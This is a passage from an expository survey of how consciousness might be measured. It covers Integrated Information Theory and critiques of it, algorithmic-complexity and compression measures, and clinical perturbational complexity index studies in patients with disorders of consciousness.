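Aaronson estimated that with about 10^14 numbers, which existing computers could handle, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain. But the machine only evaluates polynomials, as the Reed–Solomon codes in CD and DVD players do. He had to store each value twice because otherwise all the cuts would tie and the definition of Φ would give no single answer. The duplication reduces integration in the ordinary sense but ensures a large Φ, which he took as a sign that the definition is fragile.

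One objection is that real logic gates connect to only a few others. Aaronson answered that sparse circuits can integrate information almost as well if their gates form an expander graph, a network in which any small group of gates connects to many others outside it. Three wires per gate are enough. He didn't calculate Φ for such a circuit, though he was confident that someone could. For critics who require feedback, he suggested using the machine's output as its next input.

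### Tononi's conscious grid

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi, in a fourteen-page reply, agreed that a large expander network of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that a plain square grid of them would be too. (A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.) Aaronson estimates that the Φ of a grid with *n* gates grows like √*n*, while the Φ of a single line of gates stays small at any length. On that estimate, a grid would need about 4 × 10^20 gates to reach 20 billion bits, the most that Koch's on-or-off cortex could have under the 2004 definition. But Tononi does not claim that a grid must match a human to be conscious.

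Tononi defended this by recalling that common sense once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Aaronson replied that no independent measure of consciousness exists that could overrule common sense. He argued that clear cases give the word its meaning, so a measure that gets them wrong should be rejected, like a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. A reader of his blog objected that people can feel heat in many kinds of object, but each person can directly observe only their own consciousness. This objection weakens the analogy and gives a reason to doubt intuitions about grids, but not a reason to trust Φ.

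The positive case for Φ starts from features that Tononi thinks every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific way. Aaronson was more sure that his toaster isn't conscious than that every experience has these features. He also couldn't see how the features led to one particular formula, and the repeated redefinitions of Φ suggest that they don't.

Tononi also cited the cerebellum, which people can lose with little effect on consciousness. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), IIT explains this by the cerebellum's separate modules and mostly one-way wiring. Aaronson saw a double standard in assuming that the cerebellum is unconscious, when it might have experiences it cannot report, while forbidding the same assumption about a grid. Another reader answered that IIT only has to predict which part of the brain supports the consciousness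 that people do report. On that view the cerebellum still counts as evidence, but only for a claim about brains, since a grid reports nothing.

*On the utility of toy models* distinguishes "weak" IIT, which looks for signs of integration in brains, from "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with causal structure everywhere. Aaronson's examples count against the strong theory. He allows that Φ may be a good guide to which brain regions matter for consciousness, and even that a high Φ could be necessary for it.

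Tononi's last argument was that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, because we see every point as near to or far from every other. Something physical must have that structure, he said, and a grid does. Aaronson replied that a rope looks structured too, since each point on it lies to the left or right of the others, yet IIT assigns almost no consciousness to a line of gates.

In version 4.0, a line of gates closed into a ring does far better. Mayeux studied rings of *N* units in which a unit comes on exactly when an odd number of three units are on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If *N* is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring has a higher φₛ than any part of it, so the theory treats it as a single subject. When every unit is on, Φ is at least

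2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^−*N*/(2*N*) − 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This is about 27 million for 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. Mayeux checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. In that state the ring never changes, because each unit always finds three units on and stays on. Under the 2004 definition, cutting the ring into two halves lets at most 4 bits across, so its Φ could never exceed 4 bits.

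A defender could point out that the known upper bound on Φ in version 4.0 grows much faster than this, roughly as 2^(2^*N*). If the brain's Φ is anywhere near this bound, no ring that fits in the universe could match it. But nobody knows whether it is, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.

### Two circuits for one tollbooth

Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a different kind of objection in 2019, the unfolding argument.

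1. Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs for as long as a test lasts. One way to build it is to replace each loop with fresh components for every tick.
3. From version 3.0 on, IIT can give the first system a Φ above zero but must give the second a Φ of zero.
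4. The two systems answer every question alike. If their answers are good evidence of experience, IIT is wrong about one of them. If they aren't, people's answers cannot support IIT either.

The unfolded system is usually much larger than the original, so a defender of Φ could say that it tracks something about efficiency. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) rules out that reply with the example of a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters and then starts again. The tollbooth is a counter with eight states. The paper gives two circuits for it, each with three one-bit memory cells, that use different codes for the eight states.

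| Quarters received | Code in the first circuit | Code in the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The second circuit counts in ordinary binary with the digits in reverse order. Its first cell flips with every coin, its second flips when the first is 1, and its third flips when the first two are both 1. No cell depends on a later one, so there is no feedback and Φ is 0. Hanson and Walker chose the first circuit's codes at random. There, 010 leads to 101 and 011 leads to 001, so the first cell's next value depends on the third cell. The third cell's next value also depends on the first, since 010 leads to 101 and 110 leads to 010. This circuit therefore has feedback. Hanson and Walker calculated its Φ with the standard software and found it was above zero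 in every state.

Both circuits have eight states, three cells and the same behaviour. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already false if behaviour is the evidence for experience. If a difference in codes is the evidence, they think IIT is untestable, because the only reason to think that this difference matters is Φ itself. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, prove a general form of the dilemma. If researchers infer experience independently of what a theory bases its predictions on, substitutions like this refute any theory that is even minimally informative. If the inference and the prediction depend strictly on each other, no experiment can refute the theory. Since this affects many theories, it is a weak reason to reject Φ in particular. The substitution doesn't change a state count taken at the system's boundary, because that count ignores mechanism. For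 the same reason, the lookup table and Aunt Bertha had the same count.

Defenders of IIT accept that the two tollbooths differ in consciousness and deny that the codes are mere labels. They have a point, because the codes are physical conditions of three cells, and the cells influence one another differently in the two circuits. Flipping the third cell can affect the first cell in the first circuit, but in the second circuit it does not affect either of the other cells. The circuits are therefore different machines when described as combinatorial-state automata with each cell as a component.

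*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains that IIT concerns what a system's physical parts can do to one another, so two devices can run the same computation and differ in experience. It cites a 2024 example from Findlay and colleagues, in which a network of four units has a Φ of 391.25 under IIT 4.0, while a computer of 117 units that reproduces its output exactly has a Φ below 6. By the same reasoning, a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not share the brain's experience.

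Defenders can also say that reports are good evidence only in systems built like us. People trust one another's reports partly because they have similar brains, and a feed-forward copy of a brain is built differently. This seems a reasonable reply to the unfolding argument, but it limits what the human evidence can show. In people, the wiring and the functions it supports occur together, so a successful prediction about sleep or the cerebellum may be evidence that either one is the basis of experience.

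### Φ for abstract organisation

Some theorists would keep IIT's measure but drop its tie to hardware. Kanai and Ma suggested in June 2026 that IIT's units could in principle be something other than individual pieces of hardware, such as weighted sums of several hardware variables. They leave open which set of units is the system's own. Chandaria and colleagues use a related reading, which they call CF-IIT, that looks for integration in the computation.

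The choice of units can change Φ even for the two cells that copy each other. Let *x* be 1 if the cells differ and 0 if they match, and let *y* be the value of the first cell. Then *x* never changes, and *y* flips at every tick if *x* is 1. Because *y* does not affect *x*, a system with *x* and *y* as its units has a Φ of 0 in version 3.0, although the original cells have a Φ above zero.

If theorists allowed every such recoding and kept the rule of taking the highest value, the two tollbooths would have the same Φ, because each could be redescribed in the other's codes. This would answer Hanson and Walker, but it would also count the ordinary binary tollbooth as integrated, although there is no feedback between its cells. A disk whose bits just keep their values would still score 0, because each unit would depend only on itself under any code.

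Chandaria and colleagues report a 2026 study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that, after training, the middle layers of language models carry information that no part carries alone. Disabling this core harms performance disproportionately. This is some evidence of integration on the abstract reading, but it has no bearing on Φ on the physical reading. Chandaria and colleagues expect Φ to be low for a conventional chip because the chip fetches and executes its instructions one after another.

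### Counting reversible layers

Krohn–Rhodes complexity, which gave every shift register 0 and every counter 1, comes from taking a machine apart, as Φ does, but it does not depend on how the machine's cells are wired. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a one-way cascade of two kinds of simple part can reproduce the behaviour of any finite automaton, though the cascade may be larger than the original. Each input to a reset part either overwrites its contents, which then cannot be recovered, or leaves them alone. Each input to a group part only rearranges its states, so further inputs can always bring back an earlier state. Successive group parts with no reset part between them count as one layer, and the automaton's complexity is the smallest number of group layers in any cascade that reproduces its behaviour.

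The shift register scores 0 because it needs only reset parts. The counter scores 1 because its ticks overwrite nothing, so even a chain of 100 two-state parts forms a single group layer. The thermostat scores 0 and the parity machine scores 1. A three-state machine can reach 2 if its inputs include one that rotates all three states, one that swaps two and one that merges two. A machine with *n* states scores at most *n* − 1.

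| System | State count | Φ, version 3.0 | Krohn–Rhodes complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip with 100 separate bits | 100 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Shift register with 100 cells | 100 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Tollbooth, random codes | 3 bits | above 0 | 1 |
| Tollbooth, binary codes | 3 bits | 0 | 1 |

Hanson and Walker proposed this measure in 2020 as a candidate measure of consciousness. It gives both tollbooths the same value. They argue that experiments could refute it, for example by showing that the complexity of a model system rises when the system falls asleep. That test would need separate automata for the sleeping and waking system, because a single table for the whole system covers both. They describe the measure as a count of resets, but the standard definition counts group layers. The two counts differ for a shift register, which consists entirely of resets. Hanson and Walker judged the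 measure "much too simple to truly quantify conscious experience".

The measure also gives 0 to any machine whose state depends only on a fixed number of its latest inputs, no matter how complex the processing is. A device that understood the last minute of a film as well as a person does, but forgot everything earlier, would score lower than the parity machine.

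## Measuring program length instead

A 100-cell shift register has 2^100 states, but its rule fits in a sentence. Program length can measure the rule instead of the states. A program for a billion-cell register only needs to contain a larger number, which takes about 30 bits instead of 7. The counter, the camera and the laptop disk also have short rules, so they score almost nothing by program length, though they scored absurdly high by state count. The rule that takes a person from one moment to the next is presumably very long.

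If we describe only a system's behaviour, the shortest program is the same for every system that behaves that way, so Block's table and Aunt Bertha still have the same program length. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses this kind of equality in a version of Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma, where a program is replaced by the shortest program that computes the same function. A theory that makes different predictions about the two programs must be wrong about one of them, and the preprint dismisses a theory that always treats them alike as trivial. A canonical functionalist already accepts treating them alike and may not consider that trivial.

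One could also describe a system's present contents, or the change an event makes to them. These descriptions can be very long even when the rule is short, as with a disk full of noise.

### The invariance theorem

Program length depends on the universal machine that runs the program. The invariance theorem limits how much. As the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) explains, one universal machine can imitate another by running an emulator, which is a program of some fixed length *c*. Put the emulator in front of the second machine's shortest program for an object *x*, and the result is a program for *x* on the first machine. So

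*K*₁(*x*) ≤ *K*₂(*x*) + *c*,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the program lengths on the two machines. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two lengths never differ by more than a constant that is the same for every *x*. If each emulator takes 5,000 bits, a string that needs a million bits on one machine needs between 995,000 and 1,005,000 on the other.

This is enough for mathematicians who study longer and longer strings, because a fixed constant eventually stops mattering. But a bee and a person are two particular objects, and the constant can be as large as the number we wanted to measure. Let *x* be a complete description of the bee, and build a new machine out of an ordinary one:

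1. If the program is the single bit 1, print *x* and stop.
2. If the program begins with 0, run the rest of it on the ordinary machine.

The new machine gives the bee a program length of 1 and adds one bit to the program length of everything else. It is universal because it can still do everything the ordinary machine can. The theorem still holds, because an emulator for the new machine has to contain the whole description of the bee. We can build several descriptions into a universal machine and give them short codes of different lengths, which lets us rank any finite list of complicated systems in any order we like.

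This machine is contrived. Requiring the machine itself to have a short description could exclude it, but the length of that description also depends on the choice of a machine. This dependence may have only a limited effect in practice. If ordinary programming languages can emulate one another with a few million bits, a difference of a billion bits will remain whichever of them is used. Program length could then distinguish a person from a thermostat, but it would be unreliable for comparing two insects whose descriptions differ by a few thousand bits.

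### Why nobody can compute it

Even on an agreed machine, no general method finds the shortest program. The notebook gives a short proof, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a program *P*, 10,000 bits long, could report the program length of any string. We could then write a second program that does the following:

1. Go through all strings in order of length, and alphabetically within each length.
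2. Use *P* to find the program length of each one.
3. Print the first string whose program length is more than 20,000 bits, and stop.

Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have 20,000 bits or fewer. The second program consists of *P* and a few hundred bits of instructions, so it is much shorter than 20,000 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, so *P* cannot exist. If *P* were longer, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction.

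Any file compressor gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, since the compressed file and the decompressor together are a program for the original. A longer search may lower the limit, but we can never tell whether it has found the shortest program, because a shorter candidate that is still running may eventually print the original. For example, an ordinary compressor needs about 3.3 billion bits for the first billion digits of π, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them. An estimate can therefore be about a million times too high for one system and nearly exact for another, which can put the two in the wrong order.

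Program length is also greatest for data with no pattern. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of *n* bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. The notebook rejects program length as a measure of complexity for this reason, which also counts against it as a measure of consciousness. Describing a living brain at the level of molecules would take something like 10^26 bits or more, nearly all of them for random thermal motion, and describing a bowl of warm water of the same weight would take about as many.

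### Scoring an experience by the change it makes

Describing only what an event changes would avoid most of this, because the molecular detail that was there before would drop out. Mahoney (2008), in *A formal measure of subjective experience*, a post to a mailing list, proposed that the size of an agent's experience of an event is

*K*(*S*₂ | *S*₁),

the length of the shortest program that turns a description of the agent's state before the event, *S*₁, into a description of its state afterwards, *S*₂. He reasoned that people can recall what they experience, come to expect it in similar circumstances, and learn to seek or avoid it. Each of these is a change in mental state, and none of them happens to someone who was unconscious or elsewhere at the time. Two events also leave more to recall than one.

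For a deterministic agent, this number cannot exceed the new information in the input. The agent's next state follows from *S*₁ and the input *X* by a fixed rule, and a complete description of *S*₁ includes the rule, much as a complete description of a brain includes its wiring. A program that already has *S*₁ therefore needs only *X* and some brief instructions to apply the rule:

*K*(*S*₂ | *S*₁) ≤ *K*(*X* | *S*₁) + *c*.

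A mathematician might sit in a dark, silent room for an hour and prove a theorem. If her brain is deterministic and receives no input, her final state follows from her first state and the number of steps in between. Even 10^15 steps take only about 50 bits to specify, so the measure assigns the hour about 50 bits plus the constant.

A disk that records noise at 100 megabytes a second scores 800 million bits each second, because it keeps every bit it receives. Mahoney estimates the human capacity for experience from birth at between 10^9 bits, a published estimate of long-term memory, and 10^15 bits, roughly the number of synapses. The disk passes the lower figure in 1.25 seconds, and a large enough bank of disks recording at the same rate passes the higher one in about two weeks. Real brains are not fully deterministic, so a person may score more than the inequality allows. But the extra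 bits would come from noise in the brain, which is no better a reason to credit someone with experience than noise on a disk.

Mahoney accepted much of this. He argued that a compression program such as zip also recalls, predicts and in a sense gets a reward in the form of shorter output, and that with enough input it could have as much experience as an adult human. That is consistent, but he had started by assuming that rocks have no experience. Sunlight on a rock changes the motion of its molecules in ways that would take a huge number of bits to describe, so to keep that assumption he would also need to say which changes are mental.

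The measure also ignores everything between *S*₁ and *S*₂. If someone is tortured and a surgeon then restores the brain to its earlier state, the measure gives 0. Mahoney listed this as a consequence for ethics but took no position on it. The victim would certainly have felt something at the time, which seems a good reason to think that his formula measures what an event leaves in memory.

### Compression as experience

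If measuring consciousness by description length gives noise a high score, perhaps experience lies in making descriptions shorter. Maguire and Maguire (2010), in *Consciousness is Data Compression*, propose measuring a system's degree of consciousness by how much compression it carries out. Their first example is the sequence 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24. One rule adds 2 each time, or 4 if the digits of the last number sum to 2, 5 or 8. A shorter rule adds 1 to each odd prime. The first rule predicts 26 next and the second predicts 30, and anyone who finds the second seems to have understood the sequence. Maguire and Maguire take conscious experience to be this kind of understanding, applied to everything the senses and memory supply.

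Maguire and Maguire's account works well for some cases. A flame held to one leg of a chair leaves a mark, but the mark doesn't affect the other legs or how the chair responds to the next flame, so the chair doesn't combine the information. When a flame burns a person's leg, the brain combines the signal with memories and information from the rest of the body. The brain also compresses its observations of its own behaviour, and they think the sense of a self comes from this compression.

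Unfortunately, the amount of compression depends on how repetitive the data are. A device that only counts zeros can reduce a terabyte of them, 8 trillion bits, to a number of about 43 bits. Maguire and Maguire say that ordinary file compressors find only trivial repetition and do not approach the "depth" of compression in the brain. The distinction is sensible, but depth is a different quantity from amount, and they don't define it.

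A more exact proposal came from Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*. They wanted to measure how thoroughly a brain has bound a stimulus to everything else it remembers. In a database of smells, someone can change "lemon" to "lavender" by altering one entry. In a brain, the smell of lemon may have affected so many other memories that no surgeon could make the same change cleanly. If *f* turns a stimulus *z* into its stored form *f*(*z*), its "edit difficulty" is the smallest value of

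*K*(*f*(*z*) | *f*(*z*′)) / *K*(*f*(*z*))

over all stimuli *z*′ that are similar to *z*. The ratio is near 0 if the stored form of some similar stimulus makes *f*(*z*) easy to produce, and near 1 if it gives no help.

They then prove that no computable process can keep this ratio above any fixed positive level. Given the stored form of one stimulus, a program can run *f* on each possible stimulus until it finds the one that produced that stored form, then run *f* on the next stimulus on the list. The program has the same length whatever the stimulus. If it takes 1,000 bits and the stored form of the next stimulus takes a billion, the edit difficulty is at most one in a million. Maguire and colleagues conclude that either people do not have integrated experience or our language is too weak to describe it objectively.

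A less dramatic conclusion is that program length is a poor measure of difficulty. The program in the proof might need longer than the age of the universe to try every stimulus, but the measure ignores running time. Similarly, a thief without the key to an encrypted diary has no hope of changing one word and leaving the rest readable, but the diary's edit difficulty is nearly 0 because a short program containing the key can decrypt it, change the word and encrypt it again.

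When Maguire and colleagues discuss real people, they do rely on practical difficulty. They say we regard a system as conscious when it becomes too complex for us to usefully treat as a machine. On this view, better neuroscience would make people less conscious, and they come close to accepting this. They cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers gave mice a false memory of a shock by activating particular cells, and allow that if anyone could edit human memories with complete precision, the mind would be no different from an electronic smell detector. But it is hard to see why a new surgical technique should change what a patient experiences before the operation.

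### Running short models of the world

Giulio Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory (*An algorithmic information theory of consciousness*, 2017) also starts from compression but doesn't add up the bits saved. Its central hypothesis is that an agent has structured experience to the extent that it has "encompassing, accurate, and compressive models" for dealing with the world (Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, 2024). A model is a program that generates data, and structured experience is experience organised in space, time and concepts. An agent must also have an objective and a way to plan, and the experience occurs when the agent runs its model and the output matches its sensory input. In this theory, the model's length is one of the features that shape what an experience is like.

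Kolmogorov theory handles noise correctly. A disk of random bits has no short program, so nothing can run a compressive model of it. A disk of zeros has a short program, but the disk doesn't use it to predict or plan. In their conference slides, *Kolmogorov Theory*, Ruffini, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2024) assume that experience exists and set aside the question of why it does.

Ruffini's website Kolmogorov Theory compares agents on three dimensions of richness: how compressive the model is, how well its predictions match the data, and how much of the stream of inputs and outputs it accounts for. The site counts a thermostat as an agent whose whole model is "cold" and "ok". That model is extremely short and can be perfectly accurate, so the third dimension has to rank the thermostat below a mouse. If this dimension is a proportion, the thermostat may get the maximum score, because its model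 covers everything it senses. If it is an absolute amount, it grows with the size of the interface, and the theory again needs a rule for which interface to measure.

Ruffini has since tried to show that any good regulator must contain a model. Suppose that a room's temperature readings take 10,000 bits to describe when the heating control is off and 500 bits when it is on. The difference, Δ, is 9,500 bits. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proves that, given the regulated readings, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

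*C* × 2^(*M* − Δ),

where *C* is a constant and *M* is the number of bits that the descriptions of the world and the regulator have in common. Each bit by which *M* falls short of Δ halves this limit, and Ruffini infers that a regulator with little information about its world is exponentially unlikely.

The thermostat makes that inference doubtful. If its rule takes 100 bits, it cannot share more than about 100 bits of information with anything, yet it can hold a coarse temperature reading steady through 10,000 bits of random weather. The limit is tiny here because any particular history of random weather is very improbable, but the probabilities of all the histories the thermostat could handle may add up to a substantial total.

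*Navigating Complexity* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, addresses the problem that an agent cannot find the shortest program. It describes an agent that must compress pages from a large library as they arrive. After a run of novels, the agent's model compresses a research paper badly, so the agent does better to keep several models and weight them by simplicity and past success. The agent can do this without knowing how close it is to the shortest model, but a researcher who wants to measure how compressive its models are would need to know that distance.

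*Do Bonsai Suffer?* extends Kolmogorov Theory to pleasure and pain. Its formula says that an agent does well while the readings it regulates are becoming easier to describe, and badly while they remain more complex than its target. A bonsai tree that keeps trying to grow and keeps being pruned would then be doing badly, if plants are agents, which the essay leaves open. Taken literally, the formula implies that a prisoner would be better off in a featureless cell, where hardly anything unpredictable happens. Ruffini could reply that the relevant readings include unmet needs such as company, but then the result depends heavily on which readings are counted.

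*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* also favors internal models, but argues that consciousness goes with decompression rather than compression, when the brain uses a compact model to generate a detailed scene. Decompressing a file adds only redundancy, not information, but *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* argues that the brain's generative model also adds information about the context, such as how an action will change what the senses deliver. Program length still doesn't measure the act of generating, because a description that already includes the compact version, the model and the context needs at most a constant number of extra bits to produce the detailed scene.

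### Output per stored bit

A ratio might reward short models more directly. Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a short preprint, defines what he calls operational consciousness as

*κ* = successful output ÷ stored information.

The output is everything the system gets right over a chosen period, and the stored information is what it must keep to respond without working everything out again by trial and error. Fagan wants to distinguish a lookup table from a compact program that gives the same answers. Suppose each gives 1,000 correct one-bit answers.

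| System | Stored bits | *κ* after 1,000 answers | *κ* after 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 2^20 one-bit entries | 1,048,576 | about 0.001 | about 9.5 |
| Compact program | 200 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Very simple rule | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The program's score is more than 5,000 times the table's, as Fagan intended. But a 10-bit rule that gives the same amount of correct output, such as a rule for switching a light on and off, scores 20 times as high as the program. The score also rises as the system runs. After about 5.2 million answers, the table reaches a *κ* of 5, which the program had after 1,000, although nothing about the table has changed.

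Fagan compares systems on the same task over the same period, which answers part of the objection, because no 10-bit rule will succeed at a task such as an hour's conversation. But a bee and a person do not perform the same task, so we cannot use the ratio to compare them until we decide how many sentences count as equal to one flight to a flower. He also says that changing the programming language only changes the constants, but for small systems the constants matter a great deal. If a new language adds 100 bits to both descriptions, the program's score after 1,000 answers falls from 5 to 3.3 and the simple rule's falls from 100 to 9.1, so a 20-fold advantage becomes less than 3-fold.

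### Logical depth and sophistication

Two quantities from the mathematics of program length are low for both noise and very simple patterns. One is Charles Bennett's logical depth, the time that the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. The shortest program for a disk of noise contains all the noise and prints it, so the disk is shallow however many bits it holds. A disk of zeros is also shallow, because printing zeros doesn't require a long calculation.

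However, depth counts past work. A memory card that lists the best move in every chess endgame with a few pieces is deep, because a short program could produce the list from the rules of chess only after a very long search. The card is just as deep when it sits in a drawer doing nothing, and so is a copy made in a minute.

Sophistication is the length of the part of an object's best short description that captures its regularities, excluding the part that records random detail. *Navigating Complexity* describes a closely related split between "effective complexity" and a structureless remainder. If Koch's 480-billion-bit disk is full of noise, its only regularity is that it is a string of 480 billion bits. Describing that regularity takes about 39 bits for the number and a few more for the instructions, so the disk's sophistication is close to zero, even though its program length is about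 480 billion bits because the program must also pick out the particular string.

Sophistication is closer to what people seem to mean when they call a brain complex, since a brain has many regularities that no short rule captures. But it still depends on the choice of machine, and in general nobody can compute it. It also cannot distinguish a system from a record of the system. Maguire and Maguire imagine a book that completely describes someone's experience of red. They deny that the book feels anything, because experience requires something to carry out the compression. Yet the book would be about as sophisticated as the brain process it describes. Ruffini can exclude the book by requiring an agent to run its models, but that requirement concerns what the system does, which no measure of description length can capture.

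## Estimating complexity from brain recordings

Neuroscientists can record the same person's brain activity when they are awake, asleep or anaesthetised, and later ask what, if anything, they experienced. This lets researchers test a complexity score on cases where they already know roughly whether the person was conscious. *Consciousness and complexity*, a 2021 review, found 182 original studies that applied complexity-related measures to consciousness in humans. Typically, researchers record the brain's electrical activity, convert it into symbols, compute a score from them, and check whether the score differs between states.

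### Counting new patterns

Lempel–Ziv complexity counts how often something new turns up in a sequence. Read from left to right, and end the current piece as soon as it forms a string that has not occurred earlier. (The earlier occurrence may overlap the current piece, and the last piece counts even if the sequence runs out first.) Sequences of 16 symbols break up like this:

| Sequence | Pieces | Count |
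|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| Coin tosses | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

Multiplying the count by log₂ *n* and dividing by *n*, where *n* is the number of symbols, makes sequences of different lengths comparable. For long sequences, the result approaches 1 for coin tosses and 0 for the two repetitive sequences. Like the size of a compressed file, it is a rough but practical proxy for program length.

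Converting recorded voltages into 0s and 1s requires choosing a threshold, such as the median of the recording. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, report that the Lempel–Ziv complexity of ordinary scalp EEG falls robustly under the anaesthetic propofol. They also point out that compression measures how varied the activity is but doesn't directly measure integration. For example, sixty electrodes attached to sixty separate noise generators would get the highest possible score, even though their signals are not integrated.

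The speed of the activity also affects the score. A wave that rises and falls once a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, becomes about 500 ones followed by about 500 zeros. A brain dominated by slow waves will therefore tend to score low, whether or not the subject is conscious.

### Compressing the response to a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, avoids much of the trouble with noise by measuring how the brain responds to a disturbance. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, started from the same idea as Φ, that conscious activity is both integrated and varied. They calculated the index as follows:

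1. Hold a magnetic coil against the head and send brief pulses into the cortex, typically 150 to 250 of them, while about 60 electrodes record the response.
2. Average the responses, and estimate from them how much current flowed at each point of the cortex during the first 300 milliseconds.
3. Draw up a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the activity passes a statistical test and 0 everywhere else.
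4. Count the Lempel–Ziv pieces in the table. Call this number *c*.
5. Compare *c* with what a random table would give:

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*), with *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *L* is the number of entries in the table and *p* is the proportion of 1s. A large random table scores about 1. For example, if a table has 100,000 entries and 20% of them are 1s, *H* is about 0.72, and a random table of that kind would break into about 4,350 pieces. If the table from a real response breaks into 2,000 pieces, its PCI is 0.46.

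Casali and colleagues illustrate the index with one person's responses. When the person was awake, a pulse set off a chain of different responses in many areas, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a short local response, and the PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep produced activity over much of the cortex, but the areas responded in much the same way, so the table compressed well and the PCI was only 0.23.

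A low PCI can mean that activity failed to spread or that it spread without variety. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes a PCI of 0 as complete integration and 1 as complete segregation or randomness, with ordinary waking in between. This is a little too simple, because the response that stayed local also scored low.

### From healthy volunteers to patients

Casali and colleagues tested the index in 208 sessions with 52 people. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show some purposeful behaviour, but not consistently.

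| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

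The two locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people. Volunteers under lighter propofol sedation scored between 0.34 and 0.42. One person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. Awake people's scores did not differ significantly between eyes open and eyes closed, which suggests that PCI tracks the level of consciousness and not how much a person sees.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for a cut-off between conscious and unconscious conditions. They used 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, including some who had been dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but having vivid experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conditions without error. They chose it to fit these same people,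 which makes the result slightly less impressive.

New patients provide a better test of the cut-off. It put 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients in the conscious range, a sensitivity of 94.7%, along with 9 of 43 vegetative patients. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not reveal. That may be right, but none of them could report whether they were conscious, so this result cannot be distinguished from an error.

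In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in Moscow on 24 patients, with the same cut-off of 0.31. The people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off. That is 92%, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Four of 11 vegetative patients also scored above it. Three of those four were followed up six months later, and one had become minimally conscious. The low-scoring vegetative patients were not followed up, so we can't tell whether a high score predicted recovery.

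Both studies used each patient's highest score from any stimulated site, so stimulating another site can raise a patient's score but never lower it. About 71% of Casarotto's patients received pulses at three or more sites, while half of the Moscow patients received them at only one. Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores may therefore be too low.

The newest clinical work extends the method but does little to settle these questions. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes one patient soon after a severe brain injury. Behavioural tests, brain scans and ordinary EEG suggested a vegetative state, but the brain's response to magnetic pulses contained possible signs of consciousness. The case shows that the test is feasible in intensive care, but a single patient cannot show how often it is right. A Massachusetts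 General Hospital trial, *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, started in November 2024 with a planned enrolment of 120 intensive-care patients and should provide better evidence.

*A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (December 2025) summarised responses by estimating how many independent dimensions the activity moved through. The activity moved through fewer dimensions in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people. This agrees with the PCI results without relying on Lempel–Ziv compression.

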